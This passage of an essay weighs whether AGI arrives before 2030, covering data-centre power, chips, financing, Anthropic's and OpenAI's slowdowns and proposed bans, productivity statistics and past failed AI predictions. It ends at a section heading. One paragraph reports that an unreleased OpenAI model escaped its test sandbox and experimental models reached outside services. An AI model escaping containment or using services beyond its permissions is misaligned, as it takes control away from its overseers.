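Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that they would use 1,000 by 2030. AI accounts for about three-quarters of the increase, or a constant supply of 44 gigawatts. A 2024 study by Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a training run could have one to five gigawatts at a single site, or two to 45 if spread over many sites, as The Decoder reports. The world should therefore have enough electricity for a few very large training runs, but much of it may be in the wrong place. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply, and the agency expects that developers will never build some of them.

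Chips are probably the tighter limit. Each AI processor must be packaged with stacks of very fast memory, and both the packaging and the memory are scarce. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training can outpace chip production only while AI companies take a growing share of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so they have room to expand. But if their computing power grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it some time in 2028.

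AI companies also need chips to serve their customers. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because GPT-6 Astra was using so much capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

Construction time has been less of an obstacle than forecasters feared. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects the site to have more than twice the computing power of today's largest data centre by January 2028. A gigawatt-scale site still takes about two years to build, so one begun after the start of 2028 will add little computing power this decade. Most of the data centres that could produce AGI before 2030 must already be under construction or in advanced planning, and new problems with grid connections would mainly affect the 2030s.

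According to the 2024 study, a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030. It would take about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations, 400 times as many as the largest run Epoch AI lists. That run trained xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and used roughly $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations by Epoch's estimate. Companies would reach the larger size in late 2029 if training runs grew fourfold a year, or in early 2032 if they grew 2.5-fold a year.

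AGI would be delayed by less than that, because algorithms would keep improving. On present trends, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The table shows how much later it would reach the level those trends imply for the end of 2029 if growth in training computation slowed in January 2027. The first column of delays uses Benjamin Todd's split, in which computation grows fourfold and algorithms improve threefold a year. The other uses an invented split closer to Jared Kaplan's view that algorithms matter more, with computation growing twofold and algorithms improving sixfold.

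| Growth in training computation from 2027 | Delay on Todd's split | Delay if algorithms matter more |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 8 months | None |
| 1.5-fold a year | 2 years | 5 months |
| No growth | 3 years 9 months | 14 months |

If AGI were otherwise due in mid-2028, each delay would be about half as long. The first row shows the most likely result of a chip shortage, so physical limits alone would probably delay AGI by months, not years. The second column may be too optimistic, since some new algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs, and researchers need chips to test any new algorithm.

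### Money

A shortage of money could cause more delay. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put this year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, about seven times the yearly revenue of the leading AI companies. The comparison is a little unfair, because chips and buildings last for years and the cloud companies have other customers. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June finding that investment by five of the cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building at this rate.

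OpenAI's finances are more precarious. The Next Web reported that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means it spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue. According to The Wall Street Journal, its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year by the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

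Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If spending kept tripling, it would reach $150 billion in 2027, $450 billion in 2028 and $1.35 trillion in 2029. Investors might pay for 2027 if they found the company's prospects persuasive. But in 2029 OpenAI alone would need almost twice what the largest cloud companies together are investing this year. It is hard to imagine OpenAI raising that much without a comparable rise in revenue.

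Investors are still funding AI. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, concluded in August that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, and Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. If investors lost confidence in 2027, companies would still finish many of the data centres they had started, and existing chips would keep working. But growth in computation might fall to roughly the 1.5-fold rate in the table, which could delay AGI by a few months to two years. Apart from deliberate restraint, a loss of funding seems the obstacle most likely to push AGI past 2030.

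### What the AI companies have agreed to

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but says the industry must slow down. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei wants the time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

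The delay sets Anthropic's next model back by at least six weeks, but its research by less than that. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) cites a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller experiments continue and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to safety and security, after moving dozens in recent months. If they stay there, that could slow Anthropic for longer than the six weeks. The company has also held back general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, but this doesn't affect when AGI first exists.

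The essay's other new measure targets the software feedback loop. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make later models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants a law that makes every company wait 60 to 90 days.

A wait before using a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose each new model let researchers do in 85 days what would take 100 with the previous one. A 14-day wait would then set research back about two days, or about 25 days in all if Anthropic trained twelve such models before 2030. A wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back nine to 13.5 days each time, or three and a half to five months over the twelve models. The rule would matter much more if AI began to produce a better successor every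 few days, because each round of improvement would then take at least two weeks under Anthropic's rule and at least two months under Amodei's proposed law.

OpenAI had already paused some of its training twice this year. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported a pause in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported an 11-day pause in September after experimental models found a way to reach outside services. OpenAI then cut the models off from the internet and resumed training. It released Astra between the two pauses, so neither can have delayed its work by more than a few weeks.

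On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded to the wider call for restraint with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that AI companies agree on a limit to how far superintelligence may surpass people, and loosen it as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

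A low enough first limit on capability could rule out superintelligence this decade while still allowing AGI. But OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and training a model to reason can make it more capable without improving that score. Companies could therefore make their models much more capable while staying within a perplexity limit.

### Bans and international principles

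The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have a far larger effect. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the US Congress in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Neither chamber has passed it, and it will lapse if it hasn't become law when the present Congress ends in early January. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

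The narrower ban might be enough to keep superintelligence from arriving in the 2020s. Without further acceleration, the trend in time horizons reaches something like AGI only at the end of 2029, which leaves no time for superintelligence. But the ban would be difficult to enforce, because AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, and lawmakers would have to decide which of that work counts as AI improving itself.

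Britain has proposed something much milder. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill. Such principles may make AI safer, but they would not stop a company from training a larger model.

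| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Likely effect on a date before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's later pretraining | Voluntary, in force | About six weeks, unless Anthropic extends it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary trial | A few weeks in total |
| A 60-to-90-day wait for all companies | Amodei's proposal for a US law | Three and a half to five months |
| Limits on superintelligence | OpenAI's proposal, with no first limit | None yet |
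| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill before Congress, not law | None unless it passes, then a year or more |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal, not a treaty | None |

### If rivals continue

The first two delays in the table apply only to Anthropic, but the claim that AGI and superintelligence will arrive in the 2020s comes true whichever company builds them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic stopped for a year, a competitor would probably pass it within months. The first AGI might then arrive a few months late, or no later if a competitor was going to build it first anyway.

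This is why the companies ask for rules that bind everyone. Scientific American reports that Anthropic said earlier that a pause could hold only if all the leading laboratories joined and could prove they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic has since made some real sacrifices, but it has not paused.

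A binding American pause would not stop Chinese companies, and Amodei's figures suggest that they would reach the American level within a year. Going beyond it would be harder with fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger has only 7% of the computing power of the world's largest. But a developer with fewer chips could still improve its models if most progress comes from algorithms. Better algorithms also make a pause harder to enforce, because each year a smaller, less conspicuous cluster can train an equally capable model. An American pause could delay AGI by a year or more, but nobody could count on it to last until 2030.

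The effect on a forecast depends mainly on how likely a long delay is. In the invented timeline used earlier to explain medians, the chance of AGI before 2030 was 47%. A six-week delay lowers that by about one percentage point, and a one-year delay lowers it to 35%. Someone who gives a one-year delay a 30% chance should therefore put the chance of AGI before 2030 at 43%. Superintelligence would come later, so a delay reduces its chance of arriving before 2030 by more. By Eli Lifland's December 2025 estimates, each year of delay in the automated coder lowers that chance by about 15 percentage points, which is a third of the total if the coder was due at the start of 2028.

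## Comparing one decade with the 120 years before it

This decade's technological progress is far from exceeding that of 1900–2020 on any standard measure. A delay of a few months would hardly change that, though it could decide whether AGI arrives in the 2020s. American total factor productivity (TFP), economists' usual measure of technology, rose about fivefold from 1900 to 2020 and has grown by about 1% a year since. To match that fivefold rise by the end of 2029, TFP would have to grow by 70% a year for three years. Matching only the absolute gain would take growth of 19% a year over the same period.

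### What changed between 1900 and 2020

In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, the economist Robert Gordon (2016) argues that the hundred years after 1870 changed daily life more than any other century. In 1870, most Americans did hard manual work, lit their homes with flames and rarely travelled far. A newborn could expect to live to 45. By 1970, life expectancy was 72, and electric appliances did much of the housework. Gordon attributes most of this change to the "Great Inventions", above all electricity and the internal combustion engine.

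Clean running water and sewers also contributed, and infant mortality fell from 22% in 1890 to less than 1% in the decades after 1950. Greenstein (2016), reviewing the book that Gordon's article summarizes, adds pasteurization, penicillin and the polio vaccine. In 1913 a German factory began making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and the energy historian Vaclav Smil estimated that fertilizer made this way feeds roughly two-fifths of humanity. The transistor followed in 1947, the microprocessor in 1971 and the World Wide Web around 1990.

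Some of these technologies existed before 1900. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, and Karl Benz built a petrol car in 1886. After 1900, engineers improved these technologies and most people got them. Any comparison with the 2020s therefore needs to use the same dating rule for both periods. If we date technologies by when people use them, electricity belongs mostly to the twentieth century, and most of what AI invents in 2029 will belong to the 2030s. Dating them by when they were invented would exclude the power station and the car from the earlier period, but it would still include the aeroplane, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer.

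The great inventions also accounted for only part of the progress. *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019) measured productivity in 38 American industries between 1899 and 1941 and found that growth was spread broadly across them. To match that breadth, AI would have to improve farming, retailing and construction as well as software and drug design.

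### Ways to measure progress

To calculate TFP, economists divide output $Y$ by a combination of capital $K$ (machines, buildings and software) and labour $L$:

$$A = \frac{Y}{K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is usually about 0.3. If a country uses 10% more capital and 10% more labour but produces 12% more, its TFP has risen by nearly 2%. Better technology is the main long-run reason for such a rise, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) lists others, including economies of scale and the movement of resources to more productive uses.

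| Yardstick | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | Output from given labour and capital | Better health, free services, and inventions nobody uses yet |
| Income per head | Total output divided by population | The same things, and it also rises when people work more or use more machines |
| Life expectancy | Death rates at every age | Everything except survival |
| Breakthrough patents | Inventions that later inventors built on | Unpatented advances, and anything very recent |
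| Lists of inventions | Discoveries that someone considers important | How much each one mattered |

Income per head is the most familiar of these, but part of its growth came from investment in more equipment, so it overstates the contribution of technology.

Life expectancy matters more to most people than output. But much of its earlier rise came from saving infants, which rich countries can't repeat because so few infants now die. Gordon's figures show a gain of 27 years in a century. An equal gain this decade would raise American life expectancy from about 79 to about 106, so this measure is probably unfair to the 2020s.

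Bryan Kelly and colleagues developed a way to identify important inventions from the text of American patents going back to 1840. They count a patent as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents and resembles many later ones. This is less arbitrary than asking an expert to draw up a list, but it requires years of later patents for comparison, so it couldn't be used to score the inventions of 2029 until well into the 2030s.

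TFP is the best of these measures for testing the progress claim. It covers the whole economy, goes back more than a century and doesn't require anyone to judge which inventions were important. Its weaknesses matter less because the gap it shows is so large.

### How much TFP would have to grow

The calculation uses American data because the United States was at or near the technological frontier for most of the period. For 1899–1941, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, an earlier version of their paper, put TFP growth at 1.3% a year. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, gives an average of 1.45% since 1947. If the later rate also applied from 1941 to 1947, TFP grew over the 120 years by a factor of

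$$1.013^{41} \times 1.0145^{79} \approx 1.70 \times 3.12 \approx 5.3,$$

or about 1.4% a year. The two series treat education differently, so this is an approximation.

TFP would have to grow by 18% a year to increase 5.3-fold in ten years. The claim is easier to satisfy if progress is measured by the absolute gain in TFP. If TFP was 1 in 1900 and 5.3 in 2020, it gained 4.3 units. An equal gain in the 2020s would take it to 9.6, which is 1.81 times the 2020 level and requires growth of 6% a year.

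Either rate would be extraordinary. In Philippon's data, Taiwan's TFP rose fivefold in the 62 years from 1955 to 2017, one of the fastest sustained rises anywhere, and Taiwan could copy technology that other countries had already developed. For the 2020s to match the ratio, the United States would need a slightly larger rise in ten years, using technology that nobody has yet developed.

Seven of those ten years are nearly over. BLS reports that TFP in American private business outside farming grew by 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, including 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, a quarterly series for the business sector, shows growth of 1.1% in the year to mid-2026. At 1% a year, TFP will have risen by about 7% over the seven years. The last three years must then supply

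$$\left(\frac{5.3}{1.07}\right)^{1/3} - 1 \approx 70\% \text{ a year for the ratio,} \qquad \left(\frac{1.81}{1.07}\right)^{1/3} - 1 \approx 19\% \text{ a year for the absolute gain.}$$

Using a different data series changes these figures but not the conclusion. FRED's *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for United States*, which comes from the Penn World Table, puts TFP in 1954 at 64% of its 2021 level, which implies growth of only 0.7% a year. The table shows the results when this slower series replaces Philippon's after 1954. It also shows the results for output per hour of work, using Gordon's growth rates for 1900–2020 and, for the 2020s, the growth of 2.3% a year since late 2019 reported in BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

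| Measure | Rise from 1900 to 2020 | Growth so far this decade | Needed in 2027–2029 to match the ratio | Needed to match the absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, main series | 5.3-fold | 1% a year | 70% a year | 19% a year |
| TFP, slower series after 1954 | 3.1-fold | 1% | 43% | 16% |
| Output per hour | 12-fold | 2.3% | 118% | 18% |

The lowest target in the table is 16% a year. TFP grew by about 2% a year from 1996 to 2004, its fastest growth in recent decades.

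### Ratios or equal steps

The choice between ratios and absolute gains makes a large difference, and neither is obviously right. Economists normally use ratios because they assume that technology compounds, but Philippon argues that it grows linearly. In his analysis, American TFP has risen each year since 1947 by roughly the same amount, equal to 2.45% of its 1947 level.

He tested this by fitting both kinds of growth to data from 1947 to 1983 and using each to predict the next 36 years. Both fitted the early data equally well, but compounding predicted far too much growth, while equal steps came close. He then made rolling ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 onwards, and equal steps predicted better in all of them.

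Philippon's result supports comparing absolute gains, which makes the progress claim easier to meet. On his figures, ten years of normal post-war progress add about a ninth as much as the whole of 1900–2020 did, rather than a twelfth. But growth of 1% a year is almost exactly what equal absolute gains each year would produce at today's level of TFP, so nothing unusual has happened so far this decade. To match the absolute gain of 1900–2020, each of the next three years would have to add about 28 times as much as a normal post-war year.

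The steps have become larger before. Philippon finds one such increase in the American data since 1890, around 1930, when factories had adopted electricity on a large scale. He illustrates its size with a change in the growth rate from 1% to 3.3%. AI could plausibly cause another increase, but one as large as electricity's would still be far too small for this decade's progress to exceed that of 1900–2020.

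### Why growth slowed after 1970

Gordon finds that American output per hour grew by 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. Growth in education and equipment contributed about as much in both periods, so the difference comes from TFP, which grew nearly three times as fast in the first. He argues that TFP growth slowed because inventions since 1970 have mostly improved entertainment, communication and information processing, while food, clothing, housing and transport have improved more slowly.

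Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2015), in *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*, also found a large wave of productivity growth from electricity, engines and chemicals, then a smaller and shorter one from computing. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2017) later adjusted for education and the age of equipment, and the computing wave still looked much smaller. Cette, Fernald and Mojon (2020), in *Long-run TFP Growth*, found that the quality of workers and equipment leaves most of the recent slowdown unexplained.

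The computing wave was small, which weakens the claim that this decade's progress will exceed that of 1900–2020. Gordon cites one reason from the economist Gregory Clark. Services make up about 80% of the American economy, and many service jobs, such as cooking and cleaning, have hardly changed since before the Industrial Revolution. AGI could do more office work than earlier computers could, but it would need capable robots to change jobs like cooking and cleaning.

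Gordon's forecast has been too pessimistic so far. He expected output per hour to grow by 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040, but since late 2019 it has grown nearly twice as fast. In the third quarter of 2026 it rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. But *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026), a San Francisco Fed analysis, attributes about half of the growth since the start of 2023 to new equipment and to businesses working their staff and machines harder. After adjusting for these factors, total factor productivity grew by 0.7% a year, compared with 0.5% from 2005 to 2022.

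If AI had caused the improvement, industries that use AI heavily should have sped up most. Li finds that professional services did, but information, finance and education, which are also heavy users, did not.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Another explanation for slow growth is that each improvement takes more work than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

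$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}.$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth by total factor productivity (TFP) and estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s, the number of American researchers measured this way has risen 23-fold, while growth has fallen somewhat. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, has therefore fallen to about 1/41 of its 1930s level, halving roughly every 13 years.

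This could be misleading if researchers had spread out over more products, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual technologies. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but by the time of the study each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the companies they studied.

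These findings depend on defining an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Philippon would count equal absolute gains as equal progress, and by that standard each chip researcher now adds far more transistors than one did in the 1970s. But even for transistors, he thinks the right description is somewhere between equal steps and compounding. For the whole economy, his measure still shows research productivity falling, though by less, because if the yearly steps have stayed the same size since the war while research effort has grown many times over, each step takes more research.

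*Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay written for people interested in the study of progress, points out that growth can continue as long as research effort grows fast enough. AI might supply that effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, with its exponents of 0.75 for research effort and 2.4 for the level of technology, shows how much would be needed. Growth of 19% a year is 17.6 times as fast as growth of 1% when both compound continuously. If that growth raises technology to 1.69 times its present level by the end of 2029, research effort at that point must be

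$$\left(17.6 \times 1.69^{2.4}\right)^{1/0.75} \approx 240$$

times what it is now. It would also have to jump to about 46 times its present level next month, since the faster growth has to start in January. To match the ratio, effort would have to jump 200-fold next month and reach more than 30,000 times its present level three years later. The formula assumes that laboratories, factories and customers keep up with the researchers, so these figures are the optimistic ones.

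### Advances that the statistics miss

People who expect rapid progress can object that inventions show up late in productivity statistics. Companies invested heavily in computers from the 1970s, with little effect on measured efficiency until the 1990s, and Fortune (2026) compares that delay with the present. AI companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. These count as capital as soon as they are in use, but many of the products they will make possible don't exist yet, so TFP could understate technological progress for a time.

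The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate whether the economy is in a period of high or low productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model put the chance of a high-growth period at 57% based on output per hour, but only 21% based on TFP. The results were also inconclusive when the model used only data up to 1997, by which time the computer boom had already begun, and output per hour again gave the more optimistic signal. An AI boom may therefore have started without being obvious yet.

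But a boom like that of the 1990s would not be enough. If true TFP growth since 2020 had been 2% a year, twice the measured rate, TFP would still have to grow 66% a year for the next three years to match the 1900–2020 ratio, or 16% a year to match the absolute gain. Even if true growth had been 5% a year, which would mean a very large error in the official figures, the required rates would be 56% and 9%.

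Measured output also hardly captures the benefits of free services, such as good medical advice from a chatbot. If measured TFP keeps growing by 1% a year until the end of 2029, and unmeasured benefits have to supply the rest of the absolute gain, those benefits would have to be worth about 70% of US GDP in 2020, which was about $21 trillion. That comes to $15 trillion a year, or about $45,000 per American. AI is very useful, but few people would give up most of their income to keep it.

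A fuller count would also raise growth in the earlier period, probably by more. Gordon argues that official statistics missed much of the value of running water, indoor bathrooms and lower infant mortality, and missed more before 1970 than after. He cites estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that counting lower mortality triples the growth of income per head from 1900 to 1950. If measured income grew by 2% a year over those fifty years, it rose 2.7-fold. At triple that rate, 6%, it would have risen 18-fold, so the 2020s would need much more growth to exceed the earlier period.

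Unreleased systems raise a similar problem, because a superintelligence inside a laboratory could discover how to make a cheap solar cell or cure a disease before the discovery affected any statistic. If such discoveries count as progress from the day they are made, the fairest comparison is with past discoveries counted the same way, not with productivity.

### Whether a count of discoveries could rescue the claim

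The simplest measure is the number of patents. The United States granted nearly ten million between 1900 and 2020 and now grants more than 300,000 a year, so the 2020s would produce about a third as many even without AI. If AI let inventors file ten times as many applications and the patent office approved them, the 2020s could easily exceed the 1900–2020 total. That would be very weak evidence of greater technological progress, since most patents are never worth much and a high count might only mean that filing had become easier.

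Counting the famous problems solved in each period is more convincing. Of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, people solved one before 2020, the Poincaré conjecture, and AI has solved or helped to solve two in 2026. But the Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven in 2000 from problems that were still open, so the list leaves out everything mathematicians settled in the twentieth century, including Fermat's Last Theorem. A list of the problems open in 1900 would favour the earlier period.

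Mathematics is nevertheless the field where the 2020s have the best chance of surpassing 1900–2020, and theoretical computer science might follow. But the progress claim is about technology, and a proof counts as technological progress only if someone uses it to build something.

A count that covers technology as a whole has to weight each discovery, because penicillin and a better recipe for concrete shouldn't count equally. The natural weight is how much a discovery eventually changes what people can do, which takes decades to find out. In 1950, few people could have known how much the transistor would matter. If a superintelligence wrote down new designs in 2029, they could eventually count for more by this standard than everything from 1900 to 2020, and we can't use today's statistics to rule that out.

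However, if the 2020s get credit for everything their discoveries later make possible, the earlier period should too. The transistor dates from 1947, and Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Much of what AI invents in 2029 would then be partly an achievement of 1900–2020. Crediting those inventions only to the 2020s would mean counting the future consequences of that decade's discoveries but, for the earlier period, counting only what people had built by 2020.

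## Predictions of human-level machines from the 1950s to 2020

Researchers have predicted human-level machines since the 1950s, and the predictions whose dates have passed were wrong. This record is a good reason to distrust a forecaster's confidence but very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, though sceptics often treat it as a reason to dismiss forecasts of AGI before 2030.

| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Status in December 2026 |
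|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do within twenty years | Failed |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | A machine far beyond any human intellect, more likely than not by 2000 | Failed |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of AI substantially solved within a generation | Failed |
| Marvin Minsky (disputed) | 1970 | Average human intelligence in three to eight years | Failed, if he said it |
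| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers as powerful as the brain in ten to forty years | Depends on how powerful the brain is |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2002 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Open |
| Shane Legg | About 2011 | Even odds of human-level AI by 2028 | Open |

### Simon, Good and Minsky

Simon, one of the founders of AI, made his prediction in a 1960 essay, though writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted the essay in a book. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the funder Open Philanthropy, points out that Simon still expected people to have plenty of work. He thought they would keep an advantage in rough physical jobs, some kinds of problem-solving and services that depend on meeting face to face. In context, Simon's economic forecast is more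 moderate, but he was still wrong about what machines would be able to do. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

The British mathematician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good kept revising his prediction. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take between 13 and 30 years to build, provided that anyone managed it within a century. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, and he thought one would probably exist by the end of the century. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 estimate.

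Minsky's best-known prediction, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, may not be his. It comes from a quotation in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for Life magazine (Darrach, 1970). Minsky denied saying this at the time, and later called the quotation "made up". One of the scientists behind the robot in the article said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. The quotation is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky thought. Nobody disputes, however, that he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

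These men were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The largest group has been right so far. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems. Experts have therefore not consistently predicted AGI within 20 years since the 1950s, and most of the famous failed predictions came from a few people between 1957 and 1970.

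### Forecasts that are still open

Later forecasters relied on the growth of computing power. Moravec, a roboticist, estimated how soon computers would match the brain's processing power, a forecast about hardware rather than intelligence. Estimates of the brain's computation vary so widely that nobody knows whether supercomputers have matched it.

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) drew a bolder conclusion from the same trend. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He mentioned a friend's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To be more specific than they had been, he added that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

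*Vernor Vinge*, an entry on a website that collects AI predictions, marks Vinge's prediction as a failure because the thirty years ran out in 2023. That ignores the range he gave in the next few lines, which he still thought reasonable in 2003. A superintelligence built in mid-2030 would make Vinge right, but it would be too late for the claim that superintelligence will arrive in the 2020s.

Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince judges in conversation that it is human. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on it, with the money to go to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil later wrote that if a computer passed in 2033 he would lose the bet but his vision would still be "essentially correct". That is a fair judgement of his general outlook, but a four-year delay would make a forecast of AGI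 in the 2020s wrong.

Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. If it has not arrived by the end of that year, that alone would not prove his estimate wrong, because he considered that outcome equally likely.

### Is AGI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) is the best-known study of past forecasts. They started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 and kept the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. They then calculated how many years away each forecaster had expected human-level AI to be.

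Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years away. Gaps of about this length were the most common, which gives some support to the joke that AI is always twenty years away, but nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside this range. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check gave a date within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

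They found 15 predictions that had already failed, and the waits in these were similar to those in the other predictions. They took this similarity as a sign that newer predictions might have the same biases. However, a prediction made after 1950 could have failed by 2012 only if its predicted wait was fairly short, so many of the cautious forecasts could not yet have failed.

Their most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. This put Darrach, the Life journalist, among the experts and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter among the non-experts. Five people, including Good and Kurzweil,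 appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong divided the forecasters again by what they did:

| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, though Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. People who work on AGI may expect it sooner because they know more about it, or optimists may be more likely to choose that work. The table can't show which explanation is right. It also can't show who forecasts best, because most of the predicted dates have not yet passed. According to AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions*, the median date in the whole collection of individual predictions is in the 2030s.

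The collection is also a poor sample of expert opinion. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in an edited version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

### Scoring Kurzweil

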